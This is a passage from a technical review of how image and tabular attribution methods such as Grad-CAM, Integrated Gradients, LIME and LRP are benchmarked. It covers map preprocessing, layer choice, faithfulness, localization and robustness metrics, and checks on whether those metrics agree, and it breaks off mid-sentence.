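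Both rules are valid. Absolute values show which pixels mattered at all, and positive values show which pixels supported the class. Klein and colleagues chose positive values because CAM methods return nothing else, and because they wanted to score attention maps as evidence for the predicted class. The choice affects some families of methods more than others. It leaves a Grad-CAM map unchanged but can completely change an Integrated Gradients map.

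Colour images also need a rule for combining scores, since each pixel has three values, each with its own score. If the scores are 3, −2 and −1, summing them and then taking the absolute value gives 0. Taking absolute values before summing gives 6, and keeping only the positive scores gives 3. A paper that reports only "absolute values" leaves out whether they were taken before or after summing, which can decide whether the pixel ranks first or last.

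### Scale and resolution

Researchers rescale maps because some metrics use fixed thresholds or add a fixed amount of noise, so the size of a method's raw scores would otherwise affect its result. Rescaling preserves the order of pixels within a map but removes the map's overall strength. If every score in the four-pixel map were a thousand times smaller, the rescaled map would be identical. Rescaled Integrated Gradients scores also no longer add up to the change in output, so the benchmark tests a map without the completeness property.

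Klein and colleagues warn against saving maps at 32-bit instead of 64-bit precision, because in their experiments rounding produced all-zero maps and undefined or infinite metric scores.

Resolution is harder to equalise. A 7 × 7 Grad-CAM heatmap contains 49 numbers, but a metric may have to rank all 50,176 pixels of the image. Copying each number to every pixel in its cell leaves the 1,024 pixels in each cell tied, so their order is arbitrary. Bilinear interpolation breaks most of the ties by blending neighbouring cells, but the finer order then comes from the interpolation, not the model. Nishankar and colleagues found that square blocks in their CAM maps lined up with the cell boundaries on three different transformers, including two without the shifted attention windows that might have explained the blocks. The coarse grid also affects sparseness scores.

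### Settings inside each method

LATEC uses zero as the reference input for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, but zero isn't the same colour in all its datasets. For the satellite images, the listed preprocessing subtracts the average ImageNet colour, so zero is mid-grey. For the retina scans, LATEC lists no such step, so zero is black. Integrated Gradients therefore assigns zero attribution to mid-grey areas of the satellite images and to black areas of the retina scans. Other common references include the average training image, a random training image and a blurred copy of the input.

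Klein and colleagues used a fixed grid for LIME and Kernel SHAP because computing superpixels would have taken too long, especially for metrics that rerun the method many times. Cells of 16 × 16 pixels divide a 224 × 224 image into 196 segments, but the listed settings fit the regression to only ten masked images. Ten equations can't determine 196 coefficients, so much of the resulting map depends on which masks the software draws and how it chooses among the many possible solutions. This plausibly explains why both methods rank low on images for robustness as well as faithfulness, since two runs on the same image can give different maps.

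It can't be the whole reason, though. On point clouds, LIME used the same ten samples, with a separate segment for each of 1,024 points, and had the best average faithfulness rank of 14 methods (5.2). Klein and colleagues' results for LIME on images are best read as results for LIME with ten samples, and rerunning them with a few thousand would be worthwhile.

Klein and colleagues set each method's parameters by looking at its maps for five inputs per dataset. They had a sound reason not to tune against the metrics, since that would favour whichever methods had the most settings to adjust. But tuning by eye favours maps that look right, and the edge-detector comparison showed that looking right proves little. They also report that the top five methods kept their performance under other reasonable settings, but this gives little evidence about whether better settings would lift a method from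 the bottom.

LRP and the CAM methods are designed for layers whose outputs are never negative. Klein and colleagues therefore replaced some activation functions in their CNNs with ReLU before training. This makes the test fair to those methods, but the results apply to the altered networks. For ImageNet they loaded pretrained weights, so they could not make this change before training.

They left the transformers unchanged and adapted the attribution methods instead. For the CAM methods on transformers, they used absolute values instead of setting negative values to zero, because the maps would otherwise often have been empty. They later report that the ranks of CAM methods vary more between architectures than those of most other methods, and suggest that this is because the networks' internal representations differ. The different formula used for transformers may also explain some of this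 variation.

### The layer problem

CAM methods usually read a late layer, and gradient methods usually go all the way back to the pixels. Write the network as

f(x) = h(g(x))

where g is everything up to the chosen layer and h is everything after it. Grad-CAM at its usual layer explains only h, which may be just a few operations. Integrated Gradients at the input explains g and h together. If a benchmark finds that the CAM family localizes better than the gradient family, the difference may come from the layer and have nothing to do with how either family computes its scores.

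*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) tested this by running 11 methods at the same three layers: the input, a middle layer and the last layer before the classifier. To apply a method such as Integrated Gradients at an inner layer, the paper treated g(x) as the input and explained h alone. The models were VGG11 and ResNet-18, two small CNNs trained on ImageNet.

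Their test images were 2 × 2 grids of photographs from four different classes, each of which the model had classified with at least 99% confidence. For each class, they computed

L = positive attribution inside that class's photograph / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25. They computed 2,000 maps per method.

At the input, the gradient methods placed positive scores almost as often outside the right photograph as inside it, but at the last layer, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient localized about as well as Grad-CAM. Most CAM methods did poorly when applied at the input of VGG11, with a median score below 0.25, worse than a uniform map. The plain gradient still did poorly at the last layer, and RISE did poorly at all three depths.

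Part of this result follows from algebra. ResNet-18 averages each of its last feature maps over all Z positions and passes the averages to a linear layer. Leaving out a constant, the class score is

f = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) × Σₚ Aₖ(p)

The slope with respect to Aₖ(p) is wₖ/Z at every position, which is also Grad-CAM's weight αₖ. Input × Gradient, summed over the feature maps, therefore gives

Σₖ (wₖ/Z) × Aₖ(p)

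This is the Grad-CAM heatmap before negative values become zero, and L ignores negative values anyway. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives the same map because h is linear. The plain gradient is the same at every position, so it can't localize anything. Deng and colleagues gave Input × Gradient and Grad-CAM a single entry, which on this network holds for the maps as well. VGG11 provides stronger evidence because max pooling and further nonlinear layers follow its last feature maps, so the methods are no longer identical by construction.

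Rao and colleagues also blurred the input-level maps to separate the effect of resolution from that of the layer. A blurred map still explains the whole network but has less pixel-level noise. They then correlated the blurred maps' localization scores, image by image, with those of Grad-CAM at the last layer. A high correlation means the two methods tend to succeed and fail on the same images.

| Method at the input | Model | No blur | 17-pixel blur | 65-pixel blur | 129-pixel blur | 257-pixel blur |
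|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Input × Gradient | VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Input × Gradient | ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

With the widest blur, Integrated Gradients at the input of VGG11 localized better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, so much of the usual gap between the two seems to be fine-grained noise. However, the blur suits this test because each target fills a quarter of the grid, and it would help much less with a small lesion.

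Blurring barely improved Input × Gradient maps on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, a step that centres the values inside the network around zero and so scrambles the signs of individual contributions. When they added it to VGG11, blurring stopped helping there too.

A map can localize well at a late layer and still be unfaithful to the model. In another test, Rao and colleagues gave each of the four photographs its own classifier, connected to that photograph alone, so that only one photograph could affect the score being explained. They put the same class in two opposite corners. Grad-CAM marked both corners, because it applies the same weight to a feature map at every position. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient marked almost only the connected photograph. They pass this test by construction, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero, and the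 test doesn't measure whether a map is accurate within the connected photograph. But it does reveal a definite error in Grad-CAM, which is rare because there is usually no known correct map to compare against.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the comparison to seven CNNs, including ResNet-152, and to every depth. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient improved steadily towards the last layer, while Grad-CAM was poor everywhere except near it. LRP scored well at all depths, but only with suitable settings. One setting, γ, gives extra weight to positive contributions on the way back through the network. LRP localized poorly with γ values up to 0.01, particularly at the input, but did well at the common value of 0.25. Rao and colleagues think that favouring positive contributions carries the signs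 found at the last layer back to the pixels. If they are right, much of the localization even in LRP's input-level map comes from a late layer.

They left vision transformers to future work. LATEC and the August 2026 benchmark both include transformers but run each CAM method at only one layer per backbone, so neither can separate the effect of the layer from that of the family. LATEC's layers also vary with the type of input. Grad-CAM is applied to the last block of a CNN for 2D images, but for 3D volumes it is applied to the third stage of a ResNet-18 and the thirteenth block from the end of an EfficientNet. Klein and colleagues advise against CAM methods for volumes because the maps are coarse and rank low on faithfulness, which could be partly due to the layer.

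To support the claim that CAM formulas are better than gradient formulas, a study needs at least one comparison at a shared layer. Keeping the default layers can still be reasonable. Most people run Grad-CAM on the last layer, so a benchmark that does the same shows them what they will get. Moving every method to the last layer also makes the task easier, because the maps no longer explain how the network got from pixels to features.

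### What a study should state

In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions, on the grounds that every attribution method makes assumptions. Studies that follow the checklist state the five choices by which the paper classifies methods, such as the reference and the path. For Integrated Gradients in LATEC, one line is enough: the predicted class, a reference of zero after preprocessing, and a straight path with 30 steps.

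Those choices define the map from one method. A study that ranks several methods should also state what it did to make their maps comparable:

- whether it explained the class score or the probability
- how it combined colour channels and handled signs, in order
- the formulas for rescaling and enlarging the maps
- the layer that each method read in each backbone
- how it chose the settings, and on which images
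- any change to the network or to a method's usual formula
- the software library and the random seed

The software belongs on the list because of a discrepancy in Nishankar and colleagues' results. They measured how much Grad-CAM maps for ViT-B/16 changed under small changes to the image (lower is better). The average was 1.94 with a standard library and 0.27 when they reran the test on 100 images with their own short implementation. They attribute the gap to the software and the choice of layer, but they describe the same layer for both runs, so the software is the more likely cause. Grad-CAM ranks ninth of 13 methods on that backbone with the first value and would rank third with the second.

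## Scoring the maps

Once the maps are in a common form, a metric turns each one into a single number. Whether a higher or lower number is better depends on the metric.

| Metric | Property | Good score |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first (MoRF) | Faithfulness | Low |
| Deletion, least relevant first (LeRF) | Faithfulness | High |
| Insertion | Faithfulness | High |
| Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness | High |
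| Infidelity | Faithfulness | Low |
| Pointing Game and its energy-based version | Localization | High |
| Max-Sensitivity | Robustness | Low |
| Sparseness | Complexity | High |

### Deletion and insertion curves

In a deletion test, researchers replace pixels with a fill value in groups, starting with the highest-scoring, and rerun the model after each group to record the class score. This order is called MoRF (most relevant first). If the highest-scoring pixels are the ones the model relied on, the class score falls early and the area under the curve is small. In the LeRF (least relevant first) order, researchers replace the lowest-scoring pixels first, so the class score should stay high for as long as possible and a large area is good.

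Suppose we divide the bird photograph into four equal parts and the classifier gives "bird" a probability of 0.90. Map 1 ranks the parts in the order head, body, branch, sky, and Map 2 ranks them in the order branch, sky, head, body.

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, MoRF | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Map 2, MoRF | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.575 |
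| Map 1, LeRF | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.663 |
| Map 2, LeRF | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.388 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the MoRF areas:

Map 1: 0.25 × (0.90/2 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10/2) = 0.325

Map 2: 0.25 × (0.90/2 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.30 + 0.10/2) = 0.575

Map 1 scores better in both orders. If the classifier had learned to recognise branches, the probability would have dropped sharply when the branch was removed, and Map 2 would have scored better. Poolpol and colleagues used areas of this kind to score the breast MRI maps.

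The numbers depend on conventions that differ between papers. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) average the class scores after each removal and leave out the starting value, which would give 0.225 and 0.475 here. They stop after removing 15% of the pixels because further removals make the image look less and less like a photograph.

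Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most relevant pixels first. For Map 1, the probability would rise from 0.10 through 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85 to 0.90, which is its LeRF curve in reverse, with the same area. Insertion and LeRF deletion are therefore the same test if both run to the end with the same fill value. They give different results when the fills differ or the tests stop early.

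A map's score also depends on the size of the removed unit. A map that highlights a few highly disruptive pixels can score well when researchers delete single pixels but badly when they delete whole segments. Gevaert and colleagues tested both, using about 100 segments per image.

### Predicting how much the output changes

Deletion curves use only the order of the pixels. Faithfulness correlation also uses the sizes of their scores. Researchers replace a random set S of pixels and compare the drop in the output with the sum of the map's scores aᵢ over the set. They repeat this for many sets and compute

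FC = correlation of Σ_{i in S} aᵢ with f(x) − f(x with S replaced)

A value of 1 means the map's sums rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real drops, and 0 means no linear relation. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) call this metric fidelity in *Rethinking Robustness*. Gevaert and colleagues use a nearly identical metric, Sensitivity-n, with 100 random sets of n pixels. A hundred sets are a tiny sample of the possible ones in a large image, so they added a version that removes random sets of segments.

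Infidelity is the average squared error of the map's predictions:

INFD = average over I of (β × Σᵢ Iᵢaᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

I is the change subtracted from the image, which might blank out a random square or turn the whole image into noise. The constant β puts the map on the same scale as the output. Because the formula multiplies each score by the size of the change, it is suited to scores that behave like slopes. For methods that return whole contributions, such as Shapley values, one can add up the scores of the removed inputs instead.

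The change in output depends on which inputs are changed. For the earlier function f(a, b) = a + ab², at a = 1 and b = 2, setting a to zero lowers the output by 5, setting b to zero lowers it by 4, and setting both to zero lowers it by 5.

| Method | Predicted drops: a, b, both | Error, one input removed | Error, all three removals | The same, with the best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5, 4, 9 | 0 | 5.33 | 1.79 |
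| Shapley value | 3, 2, 5 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7/3, 8/3, 5 | 4.44 | 2.96 | 2.11 |

Occlusion gets a perfect score if the test removes one input at a time, since that is how Occlusion computes its scores. It comes last when the test also removes inputs together, and rescaling then brings it level with the Shapley value. All three tests are defensible versions of infidelity, applied to a function we know completely.

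### Localization, robustness and complexity

The Pointing Game records a hit if the highest point of the map falls on the labelled object. Its score is the share of images with a hit, like the hit rates in Jaheen's mammography study. It ignores the rest of the map. The Energy-Based Pointing Game uses all of it:

EBPG = Σ_{i in box} aᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

The scores aᵢ are non-negative, and the box is the rectangle drawn around the object. A map with 70% of its total inside the box scores 0.7. A uniform map's score equals the share of the image that the box covers, so large objects make the test easy. Both metrics rely on the assumption that the model should have used the object. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) argue in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* that nobody can presume this.

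Max-Sensitivity measures robustness. Let A(x) be the map for image x:

MS = largest ‖A(x′) − A(x)‖ over images x′ within distance r of x

Gevaert and colleagues scale the maps to equal length, set r to 0.1 and approximate the maximum with 50 altered copies of each image. For Integrated Gradients with 30 steps, this would take 51 maps and 1,530 backward passes per image. Lower scores are better, but a method that returned the same map for every image would score zero.

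Kiourti and colleagues argue that such scores partly measure the robustness of the model. In their example, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel caused the model to misclassify about half of the altered copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. If the prediction has changed, a faithful map should probably change as well. They instead compare maps only between nearby images with similar scores for the predicted class, using a separate generative network for each input to produce these images. This removes the most obvious source of confusion, changed predictions, but it requires considerable computation, and a model can still reach the same class score from different evidence.

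Sparseness needs no model at all. The usual formula is the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality. With the d absolute scores sorted from smallest, v₁, to largest, v_d, it is

Sparseness = Σₖ (2k − d − 1) × vₖ / (d × Σₖ vₖ)

A uniform map scores 0, and a map with a single non-zero pixel scores 1 − 1/d, close to the maximum of 1. High sparseness therefore means low complexity, but a map that marks only one random pixel is as sparse as one that marks only the right pixel.

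How the maps are prepared affects this score. The signed four-pixel map from the previous section (4, −5, 2, −1) has a sparseness of 0.29. Rescaling its absolute values to between 0 and 1 raises the sparseness to 0.44, because the smallest of them becomes zero. Keeping only the positive values and rescaling gives 0.58.

### The trouble with masked images

Deletion, insertion, faithfulness correlation and most versions of infidelity run the model on altered images, such as a photograph of a bird with a grey square covering its head. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs was not trained on images like this. If its score falls, the head may have been important, or grey squares may disrupt the classifier wherever they appear.

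Every way of filling in removed pixels has a drawback. The mean colour barely changes pixels that were already close to it. Random values destroy more information but add sharp speckle that photographs don't contain. Blur looks more natural but can leave much of the information in place.

The disruption can differ systematically between families of methods, so it may not cancel out when they are compared. A fine-grained gradient map makes a mask of scattered dots, while a Grad-CAM map makes a few solid blobs.

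*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) reports results that suggest how large the effect is. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth divided ImageNet photographs into 16 patches and deleted from each the patch whose removal hurt ResNet-50 most. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 41.9%. After they trained the network further on images with missing patches, accuracy on the same test fell only from 76.9% to 54.0%, a loss about a third smaller. The unfamiliar mask presumably accounted for some of that difference, although the extra training may also have taught the network to rely on other parts of the image.

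### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed the first well-known fix, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), in 2019. For each attribution method, researchers replace the top-scoring pixels in all the training and test images, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this for increasing shares of the pixels. Masked images are familiar to the new network because it has trained on them. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are replaced, the better the attribution method scores.

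Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because it tests a retrained network, not the one the maps explain. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird species by its head alone, although the tail would do just as well. A map that marks only the head is correct. If researchers remove the heads from the images and retrain the network, it learns to use the tails. Its accuracy hardly falls, so the correct map gets a poor score. ROAR therefore measures whether a method finds information that nothing else in the data can replace.

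Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, found a similar effect in tabular data. A network that predicts income from census records had an accuracy of 81.5%. When Katakam replaced the 5–10% of features that each attribution method ranked highest and retrained the network, accuracy rose to about 82% for four of the five methods. Katakam's explanation is that the retrained networks switched to correlated features. The five methods were also nearly tied.

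The mask can also reveal the class. If a method marks birds precisely, removing its top pixels leaves a bird-shaped grey hole, and a retrained network can learn to identify the class from the outline. Accuracy then stays high because the map was precise. Hesse and colleagues add that ROAR trains a different network for each attribution method, so differences between the networks affect the comparison.

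### Filling the gaps from their surroundings

Rong and colleagues' Remove and Debias (ROAD), from 2022, keeps the original network and makes the mask harder to see. Its noisy linear imputation replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little random noise:

new value = (1/6) × sum of the 4 direct neighbours + (1/12) × sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours + noise

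The weights add up to 1. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves the equations for all of them together. This makes the outline less visible than a flat grey fill would, and it avoids retraining.

ROAD's drawback is that the amount of information it removes depends on the shape of the mask. It fills an isolated pixel with almost the original colour, so the removal has little effect. A large hole becomes a smooth blur, which destroys the detail but doesn't look like a photograph. ROAD therefore still tests scattered and blob-like maps differently, and its rankings can change between models and datasets.

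### Training the model to tolerate missing parts

Hesse and colleagues' in-domain single deletion score (IDSDS) fixes the masks in advance. Each image has the same grid of 16 patches. The researchers fine-tune a network for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) with one random patch deleted from half of the images, then delete each patch in turn at test time. Because the choice of patch depends on neither the attribution method nor the image, the mask can't reveal the class, and one network serves for all methods. The score is

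IDSDS = (1/N) × Σₙ ρ(attribution sum in each patch, drop in the class score when that patch goes)

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation over the 16 patches of image n, and N is the number of images. A high score is good.

They scored methods on ResNet-50 with this test, with the same test on the original network, and with an ordinary deletion curve. Higher is better in every column below, but only the last two share a scale.

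| Method | Deletion curve | Single deletion, original network | IDSDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, random reference | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM has a clear lead on the original network but loses it once the network has learned to handle missing patches. The overall ranking of methods changes less, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the last two tests across all the methods compared. The scores are also low. No method that works on a standard ResNet-50 scored above 0.26, while BagNet-33, a network built to classify images from small patches, reached 0.797 with its built-in maps.

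On IDSDS, using absolute instead of signed scores cut the best Integrated Gradients result from 0.255 to 0.125. On the deletion curve, absolute scores did better. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the sign matters more when the altered image is still close to the original, as it is with only one patch missing.

The IDSDS ranking barely changes when the fill used in both training and testing is switched from zero to random values (rank correlation of 0.99 with the original ranking) or blur (0.96). However, the maps explain a fine-tuned version of the network people actually use. Hesse and colleagues found that the probabilities the two networks gave to the labelled class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, a different CNN. The fine-tuned network is therefore similar to the original, but not identical.

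A more basic limit is that IDSDS removes only one patch at a time. A signed Occlusion map with the same patches and the same fill would score exactly 1, because its scores are the drops that the test measures. Occlusion had zero error in the worked infidelity example for the same reason, as long as only one input was removed. *DECAF* (You, August 2026) reports a milder case. Kernel SHAP had the highest IDSDS in its comparison, 0.447 averaged over three backbones, but Kernel SHAP had computed its scores by deleting the same patches. *DECAF* therefore lists it separately from the general-purpose methods, the best of which was DeepLIFT at 0.341.

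### Shapes with known positions

Researchers can build data in which they know what is informative, instead of repairing natural images. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) places T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on 64 × 64 backgrounds and trains classifiers to tell the classes apart. In the simplest task, each shape has a fixed position. In harder ones, the shapes move and rotate, or the class depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign (both brighter or both darker than the background). The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise or ImageNet photographs.

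They tested 16 attribution methods on up to three kinds of model. One of their metrics is the share of a map's total that falls on the informative pixels. This is the energy-based formula with the exact shape in place of a box. No method was best in every test. On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge filter that ignores the classifier beat nearly all the methods, both when the shapes moved and when the class depended on their signs.

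Much of the trouble came from pixels that help the classifier but are unrelated to the class. Suppose one pixel contains signal plus lighting, s + n, and a background pixel contains only the lighting, n. A good classifier subtracts the second from the first to recover s. The background pixel carries no information about the class by itself, so Clark and colleagues count any attribution to it as an error. Yet the classifier uses it just as much as the other pixel, so a faithful map should mark both.

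Clark and colleagues chose their definition because people often expect highlighted features to be related to the class. That is reasonable to want from a map, but it differs from faithfulness, and a method can fail XAI-TRIS by describing the classifier correctly. They also warn that the moving shapes stand out far more than most objects in photographs.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) comes closer to measuring what the model uses. Its dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. In half of the training images, between zero and five parts were removed, so the classifier was also trained on birds without a beak, for example. An incomplete bird can match several species, and all matching species are treated as correct during training.

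At test time they remove one part at a time and compare the drops in the class score with the map's totals for the parts:

SD = ½ + (1/2N) × Σₙ ρ(attribution in each part, drop when that part goes)

A score of 0.5 means no rank correlation, and 1 means the same order on every bird.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
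| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The best of these scores, 0.79, corresponds to a correlation of only 0.58. The methods were better at finding which parts mattered than at ranking them by importance. The small differences on ResNet-50 mean little, because retraining the networks changed this score by up to 0.03.

Hesse and colleagues say that FunnyBirds does not fully represent natural images, and their later work shows that some results do not carry over to ImageNet. On FunnyBirds, Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 scores higher with a zero reference (0.587) than with a random one (0.562). On ImageNet, its IDSDS score is lower with the zero reference (0.196) than with the random one (0.255). With a zero reference, Integrated Gradients scores higher than Grad-CAM on FunnyBirds but lower on ImageNet.

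FunnyBirds is still a useful check on IDSDS, because You's version replaces parts in a way that differs from Kernel SHAP's deletions. On FunnyBirds, Kernel SHAP's average correlation was 0.299, slightly below RISE's 0.302. You's method, DECAF, scored 0.406. It compares the image with and without each part while gradually revealing both versions. Compared with measuring only the size of the change when a part is removed, the gradual reveal raised the correlation by 0.083 on FunnyBirds but by only 0.007 on IDSDS. A test that repeats a method's own intervention can evidently hide differences that appear under another intervention.

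### Mosaics of real photographs

Arias-Duart and colleagues score maps without using masks or artificial objects. They join four photographs into a 2 × 2 mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes, and compute a map for the target class. Their score, Focus, is the share of the mosaic's positive attribution that falls inside the two target photographs. Chance level is 0.5. As a check, they replaced a trained cat-and-dog classifier with a random one, and Grad-CAM's average Focus fell from 0.94 to 0.49.

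Across four datasets and three CNNs, Grad-CAM had the best average score in eight of 12 combinations, LRP in three and LIME in one. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, LRP scored 0.88, Grad-CAM 0.88, Integrated Gradients 0.61 and SmoothGrad 0.58. Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that the last two are close to random.

Rao and colleagues later found in grid experiments that using the same layer for Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, or blurring the maps, closed much of the gap between the two methods. Focus may therefore penalise fine-grained noise and the choice of layer more than the attribution formula.

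The photographs in a mosaic are real, which removes one doubt about whether the data is natural, but four scenes side by side are still an unusual input. Evidence for a class can also appear in the wrong photograph. In one mosaic, the map for "peacock" marked a round patch on an iguana's head that resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. The map may well have correctly shown what the model used, but it lowered the score. Focus also doesn't measure whether a map is accurate within the correct photograph, since all positions there count equally.

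### Tables with a known formula

Katakam's May 2026 benchmark applies the same idea to tabular data. Each of its three tasks has 20 features and three classes, and a known formula determines the class from a few of the features. In the interaction task, for example, one class has the score x₀x₁ + x₂. Katakam trained a small network on each task and compared five methods on the cases it classified correctly. Two of the three metrics are the rank correlation with the true attributions and the share of attribution that falls on irrelevant features.

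| Method | Correlation, linear task | Correlation, interaction task | Irrelevant share, interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.534 | 0.402 |
| SHAP (DeepLIFT version) | 0.642 | 0.466 | 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.432 | 0.526 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.521 | 0.431 | 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.230 | 0.629 |

The winner, AGOP-IxG, is Katakam's own method. It is Input × Gradient with a filter that keeps the directions in which the network's gradients are large across the training data.

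The correlations understate how well the methods perform, because ties in the true attributions keep the maximum below 1 for any method that never returns exact ties. In the linear task, 15 of the 20 true attributions are tied at zero, so the maximum is √(385/665) ≈ 0.76. In the interaction task, each class uses only three or four features, so the maximum is between 0.62 and 0.70.

The answer key may not describe the network. Input × Gradient, which uses the network's gradients, put 54% of its attribution on irrelevant features in the interaction task. The network had reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random errors, so it had probably used those features to memorise the errors. A faithful map should show this, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake. AGOP-IxG's filter removes some of the weak directions that the network may have used for memorising, so part of its lead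 may come from describing the formula behind the data better than it describes the network.

Katakam notes that results may differ on real tables and for models other than the one network design tested. The answer key for the two nonlinear tasks also depends on Katakam's choice to define the true attribution as the input times the gradient of the known formula. For the worked function a + ab², that definition ranks b first, so an exact Shapley value, which ranks a first, would count as wrong.

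## Checking whether the metrics can be trusted

Researchers can't simply count a metric's mistakes on natural images, because the correct map isn't known. Even when a metric compares maps with a known answer, it can penalise a correct one. Researchers can still check whether a metric agrees with others for the same property, whether its scores change sensibly when the image or the network changes, what score it gives a meaningless map, and whether its scores differ between methods at all.

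### Agreement between metrics

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett and colleagues (2020) correlated the scores from several faithfulness metrics. According to Gevaert and colleagues, the scores depended heavily on whether removed pixels were replaced with zeros or random noise, and on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to more metrics and eight datasets, and also concluded that the metrics seem to measure different things.

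Metrics can disagree partly because they test different parts of the attribution map. Of the 13 that Gevaert and colleagues describe, six test only the highest-scoring pixels, three test only the lowest-scoring ones and four use the whole map. Suppose a map correctly ranks the pixels of a bird's head first but orders the rest at random. A deletion test that removes the top 15% of pixels will give the map a high score and one that removes the bottom 15% will not, though both scores are right for the pixels they cover.

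Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics agree more than chance would predict. For each attribution method, dataset and model, they collected the method's ranks on all the metrics for one property. They used Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of numbers, to see whether these ranks were significantly less spread out than random ranks. The table shows how often this was true across the image datasets and models.

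| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0% | 33% | 100% | 27% |
| Input × Gradient | 22% | 0% | 100% | 26% |
| DeepLIFT | 22% | 0% | 100% | 26% |
| Score-CAM | 11% | 22% | 100% | 28% |
| Grad-CAM | 56% | 44% | 100% | 58% |
| Expected Gradients | 100% | 33% | 100% | 77% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 67% | 89% | 100% | 80% |
| Kernel SHAP | 78% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
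| All 17 methods | 44% | 40% | 100% | 51% |

Klein and colleagues emphasise the last column, where agreement ranges from about 27% of cases for four methods to a large majority of cases for three others. But the complexity metrics always agreed, which raises every average. For Occlusion, the faithfulness metrics never agreed significantly more than random ranks would. Random ranks would pass this test about 10% of the time, because its significance level was 0.1.

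A failed test doesn't show that the ranks were random, since 11 faithfulness ranks or 6 robustness ranks are a small sample for a test of spread. The standard deviations are more informative. On ResNet-50, the ranks that the 11 faithfulness metrics gave a method had an average standard deviation of 3.35, while random ranks from 1 to 14 would give about 3.8. On the transformer, which has 17 applicable methods, the average was 3.45, compared with about 4.6 for random ranks. The metrics therefore agree somewhat more than random ranks would, but not much more on ResNet-50.

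Metrics can also agree closely on a method because its maps are plainly bad. Kernel SHAP ranks near the bottom on most faithfulness and robustness metrics, probably because it used only ten masked images. Metrics may be good at identifying failed maps but still rank two reasonable maps differently.

Some of the agreement comes from metrics that are near-duplicates. Three of the six robustness metrics are versions of relative stability, which measures changes in the map relative to changes in the input, the network's internal values or its output. On images, Integrated Gradients ranks 11th, 12th and 12th by these three metrics. It ranks first by both Max-Sensitivity and the closely related Local Lipschitz Estimate, which divides the change in the map by the change in the image.

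Counting the three versions of relative stability as separate metrics widens Expected Gradients' lead in robustness on images. Its average rank is 4.2, ahead of the plain gradient at 5.5, and it ranks first on all three versions. If we average the three and count them as one metric, Expected Gradients still leads, but its average rank worsens to 5.8, and Guided Backpropagation comes second at 6.3.

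### Small and large disturbances

MetaQuantus, Hedström and colleagues' meta-evaluation framework, tests a metric by disturbing its inputs. A minor disturbance leaves the predicted class unchanged, and a disruptive one changes it. Researchers can disturb the image by adding random noise to the pixels, or the network by multiplying its weights by random numbers that average 1. For images, Hedström and colleagues suggest noise between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor disturbance and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one. After each disturbance, the software recomputes the maps and their scores.

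The software then calculates four numbers between 0 and 1, for which higher is better:

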